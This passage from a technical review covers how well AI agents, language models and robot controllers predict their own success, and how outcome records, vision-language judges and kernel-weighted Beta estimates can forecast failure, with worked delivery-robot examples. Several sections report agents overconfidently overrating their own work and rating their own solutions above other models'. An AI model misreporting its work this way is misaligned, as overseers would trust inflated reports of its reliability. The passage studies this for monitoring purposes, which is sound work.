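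Only one of the nine evaluations measured correctness, which it broke down by exam subject. The outside model again predicted the results better than the model itself did, at 0.19 against 0.10. The average of the other models' results did much better, at 0.83, because models largely find the same subjects hard. Three frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, although the test couldn't rule out a small improvement. The one clear effect of asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general was to lower the predicted rates of harmful behavior, by 15 percentage points when the model had only a description to go on.

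*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports a more favorable result. A model trained on records of its own behavior predicted that behavior better than a different model trained on the same records did. According to Ashuach and colleagues, this advantage was often limited to simple settings. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also objects that the advantage could arise without any introspection, because two models can differ in their training data or in what they learn easily.

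Blandfort and Pawar tried similar training on four models. Self-prediction improved on the kind of question used in training, but the gains didn't transfer broadly. The training also changed the models' behavior, just as retraining can change a controller's, so a model's description of itself could be accurate for its behavior before the training but not after.

### Agents forecasting their own success

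An agent that works through a task in many steps is closer to a controller than a model answering exam questions is. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A second copy of the same model then inspected each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

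| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC after the work | AUROC before the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Estimates made from the task description and the original code ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after seeing the finished work in all three cases, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts from how hard the task is. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence and may also have improved the ranking for Gemini and Claude. For GPT, Platt scaling on recorded outcomes improved calibration much more than this instruction did, cutting the error from 0.42 to 0.01. But Platt scaling doesn't change the ranking, so the corrected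 estimates would still be of little use for deciding which work to check.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models learn from seeing their own failures. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The model could decline any contract and could see its earlier attempts and results. The team chose the contracts so that the model could solve half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even.

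Even the models that improved did so mostly by becoming more cautious overall, and were little better at telling which contracts they could fulfil. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%. On longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 instead grew less confident, with its average estimate falling from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. The estimate fell by similar amounts in attempts that went on to succeed and those that went on to fail.

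Models may also rate their own work more favorably. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 percentage points higher than those of another company's model, although Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's solutions higher than its own. The estimates were too high whichever model had written the solution, so self-preference doesn't explain the overconfidence.

Models predict their own success better when they are trained on outcomes than when they are only asked. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language-model agent to state, at each step, the chance that the whole episode would succeed. In three simulated environments, two text-based worlds and an online shop, the AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

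But much of this could come from how long the episode had lasted. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, beating the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that these two numbers could explain, its AUROC was still 0.63 to 0.81, so the agent had learned something beyond them.

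Hathidara also separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines. In a live test, the trained agent could predict from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but had more trouble distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Similarly, the delivery robot would be able to identify hard doors but would have more trouble predicting which attempts at a hard door will fail. A record of its performance by type of door already shows which doors are hard.

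### Confidence in robot controllers

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that robot controllers' action probabilities were miscalibrated and proposed two corrections: combining the results of several prompts and applying Platt scaling to each dimension of movement separately.

How well uncertainty predicts success depends heavily on how it is measured. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* measured the rank correlation between each controller's average uncertainty on a task and its failure rate there. The best measure of disagreement between two trained controllers had a correlation of 0.75, and a measure taken from a single controller's actions reached 0.43. The uncertainty of the part of the network that processes images and language had a correlation of −0.09, too weak to be useful. These correlations use averages over whole tasks,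 so a high one doesn't mean that the measure can identify individual failures.

Recorded outcomes can improve the weaker signals, as in the temporal-difference and OpenVLA experiments in the previous section. Godwin also trained three small predictors on OpenVLA's internal features without changing the controller. They ranked failures with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.64, compared with 0.45 for OpenVLA's raw confidence. Because all three used OpenVLA's features, the experiment doesn't show whether an outside model with the same record would have done equally well.

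### Information in the model and information it can report

A network can contain information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Mistral-7b-instruct, a small language model, on TriviaQA questions. A probe that read the model's features at the words of its answer detected errors with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was correct.

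In another test, the model generated 30 answers to each question and the probe picked one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong. The features must therefore have contained information that the model didn't use when answering normally.

The probe was trained on graded answers and the model's verdict was not, so the probe's advantage comes partly from a record of outcomes. The advantage also depended on the subject. When probes trained on one dataset were tested on another, they rarely did better than a simple score based on the model's output probabilities.

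In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) planted information in a language model, then measured separately whether the model contained it and whether the model could report it. They showed the model nine numbered sentences, altered its internal features for one of them without changing the text, and asked it to name the altered sentence. Early in training, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered correctly 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of training, the model reached 89.6% and the probe 99.1%.

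The model's score also depended on which layer the team altered. When they altered a slightly later layer of the fully trained model, its accuracy was only 37.7%. A low score in one test therefore doesn't prove that a model can't report on its internal state. A probe identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even before training, when the network's weights were random, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe finds.

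*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes between information that a system contains, information that affects its decisions, and information that its self-assessment can use. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer challenges 1,000 of an agent's conclusions, of which 100 rest on sound reasoning. The agent decides which conclusions to keep using an internal signal that is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the others. Its self-assessment can't use that signal and relies on a different clue.

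The self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But it rejects 101 conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of those are sound, so letting it overrule the agent would make the results worse. The same could happen in a robot arm whose features distinguish a firm grip from a slipping one. The controller might already use that difference to tighten its grip without changing the confidence it reports.

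## Recording states and outcomes

Errors in the record of outcomes carry over into any estimate based on it. Many come from early decisions about what counts as one case and how to label it.

### Frames, maneuvers and episodes

An entry in the record could cover a single camera frame, a maneuver such as turning to face the door, or a whole episode. Frames suit questions that have an answer at every moment, such as whether a detector has found the doorway in the image. Whether the robot gets through is known only at the end of the attempt, so the episode is the natural unit here. Episodes shouldn't be too long, because if a delivery passes twenty doorways, a crash at the last one reveals little about the first. Each of the delivery robot's episodes therefore covers one doorway.

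A monitor also needs estimates partway through an attempt. Every state s that the robot passes through can be treated as a starting point, so the final outcome gives one observation of p(s) for each state. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to robot arms. The monitor scores the state each time the controller chooses its next few movements, and after the episode it learns from all those states, each labelled with the final outcome. An early state may therefore get a failure label even if success from it was likely. If 95 of 100 attempts that begin in the same way succeed, their labels average 0.95, which is the right estimate.

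Failed episodes often last longer than successful ones, because the controller keeps trying until time runs out. Suppose nine successes take 10 steps each and one failure takes 40. The record holds 90 states from successes and 40 from the failure, so counting states gives a failure rate of 31% instead of 10%. Jadhav and colleagues correct this by giving each state a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of states in its episode.

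An episode's length can also reveal its outcome, as it did with Hathidara's language-model agent. In one of Jadhav and colleagues' simulated test sets, elapsed time alone flagged every failure, with false alarms on only 10% of successes. Such an alarm comes too late to be much use. When the team cut every episode to the length of the task's shortest one, the AUROC of elapsed time fell to 0.5.

### Who or what decides the outcome

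People can watch each attempt and write down the result, but they need a precise rule for what counts as success. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and tipped the cup over as it put it down. Two of the researchers considered this a failure and a third a success. Video can make the decision harder. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), one person labelled 200 clips of robots from public datasets and, for 65 of them, could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. It is better to record such cases as unclear than to guess.

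A simulator tracks every object's position, so a rule can label each attempt automatically. But a single label doesn't show how an attempt failed. In a bowl-stacking task that *SPECOLA* (2026) examines, the benchmark gave all six of one controller's failures 15 out of 100. SPECOLA instead calculates how far each attempt was from meeting each of six requirements, such as having neighbouring bowls at most 4 cm off centre. Rules can also work on physical robots if sensors supply the measurements. For example, a rule could count the delivery robot as successful if it ends up past the door and its bumper switch never closes.

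During testing, engineers can also fit the robot with a better sensor than it will have in use. Researchers at Oxford did this with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Ideally, the extra sensor fails for different reasons than the controller's own sensors. If the labels come from the same camera that steers the robot, a glass door that the controller doesn't detect will be missing from the labels too.

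### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, so engineers can give it the robot's instruction and a video of the attempt and ask whether the robot succeeded. Chen puts the computing cost of one such judge, RoboJev, at about $0.19 per 1,000 attempts.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them recorded on real robots. The outcome labels came from the sources. About a quarter of the attempts were checked by hand, and any with wrong or ambiguous labels were replaced. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, whereas in most earlier benchmarks researchers caused the failures on purpose. Judges were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and of failures that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

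The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. Judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, and badly when it depended on whether two things had made contact. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, none scored above 0.60. Cropping the video to the part of the scene that determined the outcome raised Gemini's score by only 0.02, because it corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

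All five models built to detect robot failures scored below the general-purpose models they were made from, two of them by less than 0.01. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so always answering "failure" would have been almost as accurate. On a balanced sample of 60 attempts from the same source, RoboFAC-7B labeled all 30 failures correctly but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. The strongest model with readable reasoning, Gemma-4-31B-it, tended to make the opposite error and label doubtful cases as successes. In one video, an apple fell on its way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning described it as clearly visible inside the bowl.

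The accuracy of newer models still varies a lot with the setting. Chen measured a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for RoboJev on a type of robot arm it had trained on, and 78.2% on attempts from labs that were not in its training data. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did not have RoboJev's special training, but their accuracy also fell, from 93.3% to 77.8% and from 91.9% to 73.9% respectively. The second set of attempts was therefore probably harder in itself.

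An error rate like this can badly distort a record in which failures are rare. Suppose a judge that correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures labels the delivery robot's 1,000 attempts, of which 950 succeeded and 50 failed. It labels about 218 of the successes as failures, along with 38 or 39 of the real failures. The recorded success rate is 74% instead of 95%, and 85% of the recorded failures are false.

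A hand-checked sample can correct the rate. If the judge recognizes a share a of successes and a share b of failures, and it reports a success rate q, the true rate is

p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

Here the formula gives (0.743 + 0.77 − 1) / 0.54 = 0.95. It doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and a and b may differ between kinds of door, so each kind needs its own sample. Each kind also needs new samples over time, because judges can get worse as the controller improves.

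Automatic labels for the type of failure are even less reliable. In a test reported in *F4R* (2026), the best general-purpose model named the cause of a failure correctly in 65% of cases. In *Mulligan*, a model estimated how far each attempt had progressed on an eight-stage scale. Its estimates matched a person's on 12 of 19 attempts and were within one stage on 18.

### How many cases are 3,000 frames?

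Suppose an engineer records whether a car's detector works correctly in each of 3,000 frames, 300 from each of 10 drives. Frames from one drive share the same road, weather and often the same parked cars, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how strongly. It is 0 if frames from the same drive are no more alike than frames from different drives, and 1 if every frame in a drive has the same outcome. With n frames in total and m per drive, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative is

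n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If ρ = 0.3, the effective number of cases is 3,000 / 90.7, or about 33. For a measured success rate of 90%, the 95% margin of error is then about ±10 percentage points, compared with ±1 point if the frames were treated as independent. Recording twice as many frames per drive would leave the effective number at about 33, but recording ten more drives would double it to about 66. If every frame has the same outcome as its drive, ρ is 1 and the 3,000 frames count as 10 cases.

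When frames are split at random, the test data contain near-copies of the training data. The problem shows up when a model scores much better on this split than on a split by drive. *FLINT* (2026), a paper on judging which terrain a vehicle can cross, splits its data by run for this reason. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), the road-vehicle standard ISO/PAS 8800 lists nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence.

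Treating each whole drive as one sample isn't always practical. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) cuts drives of up to 50 minutes into 10-second clips to get more samples. Neighbouring clips still show the same road and sky, so they are not fully independent. Dependence can also extend beyond a single drive. *CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam videos, recommends estimating uncertainty by resampling whole uploads or, better, all the videos from one channel together.

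### When a person takes over

If a porter grabs the delivery robot just before it reaches the door frame, nobody finds out whether it would have got through. Suppose porters step in on 15 of the 50 attempts at narrow, dim doors, and the robot succeeds in 28 of the other 35. Leaving out those 15 attempts gives a success rate of 80%. But if the robot would have failed all 15, its true rate is 28 in 50, or 56%, and if it would have succeeded in all 15, the rate is 43 in 50, or 86%. The record can't narrow this range, and the 80% is probably too high, because porters step in when an attempt looks dangerous.

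Counting takeovers as successes is worse, because it overstates how often the controller succeeds alone. In *Mulligan*, robot and operator together completed 98% of the attempts made to collect training data. After the last round of training, the best controllers working alone succeeded in 76%, 72% and 34% of test attempts at the three tasks. Counting every takeover as a failure understates the controller's success rate, since operators sometimes step in when the robot would have succeeded. *Mulligan* therefore measured success in separate attempts without intervention.

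Letting a car continue without the operator taking over is too dangerous on a public road, so Waymo simulated what would have happened. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, started each simulation from the car's position and speed when the operator took over. If the simulated car ran into the recorded path of another road user, they replaced that path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but the simulations still produced 29 contacts. Only 18 contacts actually happened in over 6.1 million miles, so a log of actual events would have missed most of the combined total. The simulated count depends on the models of human reactions, which gave only one response to each situation.

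A log that contains more starts than outcomes is a warning, especially if the missing outcomes cluster at the doors that porters consider difficult.

### Outcomes from an older version

An update can change p(s) at every door, so each entry must include the version of the controller that produced it. *Mulligan* retrains its controller only between rounds, so that all outcomes from one round come from the same controller. Schwall and colleagues ran their simulations with the software that was in the car at the time. Waymo had used the 2019 takeovers to improve later versions, so testing those versions on the same events could have been misleading.

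Models trained on old outcomes can also become outdated. On recorded runs of four robot controllers, Jadhav and colleagues found that a failure monitor's AUROC fell from 0.62 on its original task to 0.536 after an unannounced change to both the task and the controller's weights. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

Retesting the same few starting positions after every change is a direct way to notice when old results no longer apply. Kress-Gazit and colleagues retested a shirt-folding controller after reorganizing their lab, and its record fell from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in 8. If the success rate had not changed, a result that bad would occur only about once in 500 times. The controller was the same but its surroundings were different, so the date and place of each trial also belong in the record. Old entries can then be dropped, for instance by using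 a sliding window of recent episodes, or kept if the retest shows no change.

### Logging starting conditions and failure types

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that one person write the success criteria before the tests and another judge the attempts. Evaluators should reproduce each starting position, for example by laying an earlier camera image over the live one. When comparing controllers, they should alternate between them in one session without knowing which is running. Success can depend heavily on the starting position. Two shirt-folding controllers succeeded in 72% and 80% of attempts overall, but both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. Testing one controller mainly from the easy positions would have made it look far better.

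They also recommend recording how each attempt failed. Two controllers that had to put an energy bar on a tray succeeded 13 and 14 times in 20 attempts each. The first failed mostly by missing or dropping the bar, whereas the second picked it up every time but sometimes failed to put it on the tray. An engineer would fix these problems differently.

Later work has made the advice more specific. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol from the Toyota Research Institute with 50 physical attempts per task, controller and condition, run blind and in random order. Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), adds timing and the versions of the model and code to the list of things to document.

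### Six entries for the delivery robot

The entries below give the door's width, the light and the robot's angle to the door at the start of each attempt. Version 2.1 is the current controller.

| Attempt | Starting state | Version | Event | Y | Failure type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 cm, 300 lux, 2° | 2.1 | Drove through cleanly | 1 | None |
| 2 | 74 cm, 20 lux, 12° | 2.1 | Stopped at the door and gave up | 0 | Task failure |
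| 3 | 74 cm, 20 lux, 4° | 2.1 | Retried the same door a minute later and got through | 1 | None |
| 4 | 75 cm, 25 lux, 8° | 2.1 | Got through; video judge reported success, but bumper recorded a collision | 0 | Harmful failure |
| 5 | 73 cm, 15 lux, 15° | 2.1 | Porter took over just before the door frame | Unknown | Unknown |
| 6 | 76 cm, 30 lux, 5° | 2.0 | Drove through cleanly | 1 | None |

All the attempts except the first were at narrow, dim doors. Working alone, version 2.1 succeeded in one of the three attempts with known outcomes. Including the takeover puts its success rate between one in four and two in four. Even that range overstates the evidence, because two of the four attempts were at the same door within a minute of each other. Trusting the video judge, counting the porter's rescue as a success and ignoring which version was running would give four successes in five, or 80%.

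## Estimating success from outcomes in nearby states

Estimating p(s) from past outcomes requires a rule for how much each attempt counts. The strictest rule counts only attempts made from state s itself.

### Counting at one doorway

Suppose the delivery robot has tried one doorway five times and got through three times. Its success rate there is 60%, but five attempts are weak evidence, and after a single success the rate would have been 100%. A Beta distribution expresses both the estimate and its uncertainty. It is a curve over the possible values of the success probability θ, and two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape:

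density of θ ∝ θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1).

Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it treats all values of θ as equally plausible before the first attempt. Bayes' rule then multiplies the curve by θ for every success and by 1 − θ for every failure. After k successes in n independent attempts, Beta(1, 1) has become Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). The estimate is the mean of the distribution, and the standard deviation shows how uncertain it is:

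mean = α / (α + β), standard deviation = √(αβ / [(α + β)²(α + β + 1)]).

Three successes in five attempts give a Beta(4, 3) distribution, with a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.17. Thirty successes in 50 attempts give Beta(31, 21), with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The prior, or starting distribution, counts as one extra success and one extra failure, so it matters less as the record grows.

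Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, used counts to estimate the probability of success for a simulated robot learning to reach a table by crossing six rooms. For each room and action, they divided the number of times the action had been part of a successful episode by the number of times the robot had taken it. They then tested whether learned values could replace the counts. One method learned a success probability alongside the controller, by moving each estimate a little towards the estimate for the next step. Another needed no extra learning because it converted the controller's existing prediction of future reward, Q, into a success probability with the formula ½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1, where R is the reward for success.

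When the robot's moves sometimes went astray, the mean squared difference from the counts was 0.005 to 0.007 for the converted values, depending on the action, and 0.015 to 0.017 for the separately learned probabilities. It was 0.017 to 0.027 for a copy of the counts with random noise added, so the learned probabilities were not much closer to the counts than the noisy copy was.

Closeness to the counts is an imperfect test, though, because the counts include failures from early in training, when the robot was much worse. The conversion formula also depends more on how far away the reward is than on how risky the route is. In these experiments, a reward lost 10% of its value for every step of delay. A guaranteed success ten steps away therefore has Q = 0.35R, which the formula converts to a 77% chance of success.

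In another of the team's tasks, a robot arm sorted objects using camera images. Counting was impossible because the same image practically never occurs twice, so the team used only the converted values and had no counts to check them against. The delivery robot has the same problem if its state includes the exact light level and its angle to the door.

### Counting similar attempts in part

In 2011, Goetschalckx, Poupart and Hoey, in *Continuous Correlated Beta Processes*, proposed letting each outcome count in part at similar states. A kernel K(s, s′) gives a past state s′ a weight between 0 and 1 according to its similarity to the present state s. Each past success adds its weight to α, and each past failure adds its weight to β:

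α(s) = α₀ + sum of K(s, s′) over past successes,
β(s) = β₀ + sum of K(s, s′) over past failures.

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K(s, s′) = exp(−d²/l), where d is the distance between the two states and l is the length scale, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the robot reaches a door of a width it has never tried, and that only width matters. With l = 100 cm², four past attempts get these weights:

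| Difference in width | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 0.9 | Success |
| 5 cm | 0.8 | Success |
| 8 cm | 0.5 | Failure |
| 15 cm | 0.1 | Failure |

The prior is Beta(1, 1). The weighted successes add 1.7 to its first parameter and the weighted failures add 0.6 to its second, which gives Beta(2.7, 1.6). The estimated success probability is 2.7/4.3 = 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Without the prior, the estimate would be 1.7/2.3 = 0.74.

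If every recorded door differed from the new one by 40 cm or more, each weight would be about 0.0000001 or less. The distribution would stay at Beta(1, 1), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. If the robot had instead succeeded in 50 of 100 attempts on similar doors, the mean would also be 0.5, but the standard deviation would be 0.05. The estimate is therefore of little use without the standard deviation, which shows whether it comes from evidence or only from the prior.

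The k-nearest-neighbour method doesn't give this warning. It finds the k most similar past attempts and reports the share that succeeded. In the example, it gives 100% for k = 2, 67% for k = 3 and 50% for k = 4. These estimates would be the same if all four doors were 40 cm further away, because the method uses distance only to rank the attempts. Its advantage is that it adapts to the density of the record, using attempts from a small area where there are many and from a larger area where there are few.

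Goetschalckx and colleagues acknowledge that sharing outcomes in this way doesn't follow Bayes' rule, so the standard deviation is only a rough guide. The established alternative, a logistic Gaussian process, also needs approximations, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of attempts, while the kernel method's grows in proportion to that number. In a test with one input variable and up to 1,000 observations, the two methods had similar errors, but the kernel method was far faster.

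### Setting the length scale

The estimate depends heavily on the length scale l. If l is close to zero, past attempts don't count and every new door gets the prior, while a very large l counts every attempt fully and gives every door roughly the average success rate. For the four attempts in the table, l = 10 gives an estimate of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.26, and l = 1,000 gives 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.19. The second standard deviation is smaller because l = 1,000 treats doors that differ by 15 cm in width as nearly identical, so it doesn't show that the second estimate is better.

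Recorded outcomes can help in choosing the length scale, but Goetschalckx and colleagues found that picking the one that made the training data most likely worked badly. When they adapted their method to recognize handwritten digits, it misclassified 11% of the test images with that length scale and 3% with the best one they tried. They recommend choosing the length scale on separate data.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, set a length scale for each of three robot tasks. They recorded 50 attempts by a controller that succeeded about half the time, then ran 50 more and chose the length scale with which the first 50 best predicted the outcomes of the second 50. The chosen length scale was 0.72 for pushing a block, 2.1 for driving a real robot through a door and 4.1 for a simulated version of the driving task. A length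 scale from one task may therefore be badly wrong for another.

### Eight drives along one route

In *Learn from experience*, Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) tested whether a car could use such a record to predict where its pedestrian detector would fail. They introduced the term "performance record" for the stored results. Over six months, they drove the same route through Milton Keynes, England, eight times in different conditions, covering 60 km and collecting about 70,000 images. They counted each correct detection as a success and each false alarm or missed pedestrian as a failure.

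Labelling so many images by hand was impractical, so a lidar detector provided the reference labels. On a sample with 3,627 hand-labelled pedestrians, scores based on lidar correlated strongly with scores based on the hand labels. But the lidar detector sometimes missed people the camera found, so those correct detections were recorded as false alarms.

The team compared two definitions of similarity. The first used all past observations within a set distance of the car's GPS position. The second used a navigation system that matches the live camera image to images from earlier drives, so it selected observations from nearby places that also looked similar. At night, for example, it should favor observations made at night. Both methods started from a Beta(1, 1) prior. The car offered to drive itself if, under the resulting distribution, its probability of success was more likely than not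 to be above 0.6. Otherwise, it asked a person to drive.

For each drive, the record came from the other seven. The table gives the results for an older detector (a support vector machine) and a neural network:

| Detector | Matching | Wrongly refused to drive | Wrongly offered to drive | Driven autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Location | 51.4% | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| Support vector machine | Location and appearance | 27.7% | 12.4% | 41.3% |
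| Neural network | Location | 39.7% | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Neural network | Location and appearance | 30.7% | 14.1% | 32.7% |

A refusal was wrong if the detector made no error in that image, and an offer was wrong if the detector made at least one. The figures are consistent if they are all shares of the total number of images. On that reading, the older detector made an error in about 43% of all images, and in 30% of those where the car offered to drive using appearance. For the neural network, the figures are 51% and 43%. The car used the record to pick out easier stretches of road, but both detectors still made many errors on them.

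Matching by location produced few wrong offers mainly because it produced few offers. With the older detector, it led to wrong decisions in 53% of images, compared with 43% for always driving. A comparison at equal levels of autonomy is fairer. When the car drove itself for half of the route with the older detector, adding appearance reduced wrong offers from 18.4% to 15.9% and wrong refusals from 19.1% to 17.3%. Adding appearance also reduced both kinds of error at 30% and 70% autonomy. It helped the neural-network detector less, possibly because that detector was already less sensitive to changes in lighting.

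Another difference is that the record estimates the chance that one detection is right, whereas the test counted an image as a failure if it contained a single error. If an image contains five detections, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59%.

Using location lets the car estimate its performance along a route before setting out. Location also accounts for some failures that seem to be caused by appearance. For example, a bicycle rack that the detector mistakes for a person stays in the same place, and a tunnel makes the image too dark on every drive. Hu and Kantor (2018), in *Compensating for Context by Learning Local Models of Perception Performance*, found that local records could also predict failures in visual odometry, which estimates a robot's movement from its camera images.

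Gurău and colleagues acknowledge that their system's decisions changed too often to be practical. In one test with the neural network, the system switched between allowing and refusing autonomous driving about once per metre on average. They cite research showing that a driver can need up to 15 seconds to take back control, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 200 metres. Their longest run of correct predictions without a switch was 55 metres.

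### A person, a fixed controller and a learning one

Rigter and colleagues used the kernel method to decide, before each episode, what should control a robot. The options were a person with a gamepad, a fixed controller and a controller that was still learning. A demonstration by the person always succeeded and counted as 1 unit of human effort. A failure by either controller counted as 5 units, because someone had to recover the robot.

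For each controller, the system estimated the success probability p and its standard deviation σ from the starting state, and calculated an optimistic cost:

5 × (1 − p − aσ),

where a sets the degree of optimism. It then chose the cheapest option. With the earlier estimate of 0.63 and standard deviation of 0.21, the expected cost of a controller is 1.86, so the person is cheaper. With a = 1, the optimistic cost is only 0.81, so the controller gets to try. Trying uncertain cases is useful while a system is learning and failures are cheap, but it would be the wrong approach to harmful failures.

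The prior had the same effect. Rigter and colleagues chose α₀ = 0.245 and β₀ = 0.0612, which give a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Their system therefore tried a controller in an unfamiliar state, whereas the Oxford car, which started from Beta(1, 1), did not drive where it had no record. Their prior is also weak, so one failure in an identical state would cut the estimate from 80% to 19%. With Beta(1, 1), the estimate would fall only from 50% to 33%.

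The system used only outcomes from the last 50 episodes because the learning controller kept changing. It recorded every state in an episode with that episode's final outcome, which can make the estimate far too certain. If ten states from a single successful episode each have a weight of 0.9, they add nine successes, and the estimate rises to 99% with a standard deviation of 0.03. Dividing each state's weight by the number of states in its episode, as Jadhav and colleagues did for their failure monitor, would prevent this.

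On a real robot that had to drive through a partly closed door, the team compared their method with a simpler rule that used all the demonstrations first and then let the learning controller drive. Each method had one run of 400 episodes and used 142 demonstrations. The total cost was 442 with the estimates and 517 with the simpler rule, which corresponds to 60 and 75 failures. With only one run each, the difference could be due to chance. The experiment did not include the fixed controller.

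Simulations with 15 runs per method give firmer evidence:

| Method | Block pushing, average cost | Driving, average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel estimates, person or learning controller | 758–820 | 358–438 |
| Kernel estimates, with the fixed controller added | 746 | 433 |
| All demonstrations first | 934–1,029 | 349–517 |
| Choice by each controller's recent average cost | 1,178–1,266 | 473–505 |
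| Fixed controller only | 1,613 | 443 |

The ranges cover the settings the team tried. Choosing by average cost, which ignores the starting state, did much worse than the kernel estimates in block pushing. This suggests that estimates for each state helped, although the methods also differed in how they explored.

In the driving task, the simpler rule did as well as the kernel estimates or slightly better. With 130 initial demonstrations, its cost was 349, compared with 358 for the best version of the kernel method, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Rigter and colleagues suggest that early demonstrations helped because the robot could learn this easy task from demonstrations alone. But the rule works only with a suitable number of demonstrations. With 70, its cost was 517.

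These experiments measured human effort, not whether the estimated probabilities were right. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) adds that the method does not account for how much a demonstration will improve the controller later. It also handles only success and failure, not degrees of performance, and uses a simple kernel that may not suit more complex problems.

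### Choosing what counts as near

Every method so far depends on a measure of distance, which is affected even by the choice of units. Suppose the robot reaches a 74 cm wide door in 20 lux of light. It has made one past attempt at a 74 cm door in 60 lux and another at a 92 cm door in 25 lux. If the distance treats 1 cm and 1 lux as equal, the attempt at the wider door is closer (18.7 against 40), although width may matter far more than light. Dividing each variable by its own length scale corrects this, but the engineer then has to fit those scales.

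Comparing states on more variables can make all past attempts seem far away. Suppose a record contains 1,000 attempts, spread evenly and independently over the range of each variable. If "near" means within 10% of the range on either side, then on average about 200 attempts are near in one variable, eight in all of three variables, and 0.0001 in all of ten.

The distances also become more alike as the number of variables, D, grows. For two random points with coordinates between 0 and 1, the squared distance is a sum with one term per variable. Its average grows in proportion to D, but its standard deviation grows only with √D. The standard deviation falls from 84% of the average with two variables to 19% with 40, so the nearest past case is not much nearer than a typical one. A Gaussian kernel then tends to give every case a similar weight, which is close to zero if the length scale is small.

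Rigter and colleagues used states with 32 to 40 variables, most of them distances measured by a laser or depth camera. Their method could still work with this many variables because the readings were not independent. In the door experiment, starting states differed only in the robot's position, its heading and the door's position. Camera images with thousands of independently changing pixels would be harder to compare.

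A network's internal features are a shorter description, and they may ignore irrelevant differences such as the color of a wall. But if the controller computes the same features for a glass door and an open doorway, as in the earlier example, the distance between the two is zero, and the robot's successes at open doorways count fully toward the estimate for the glass door.

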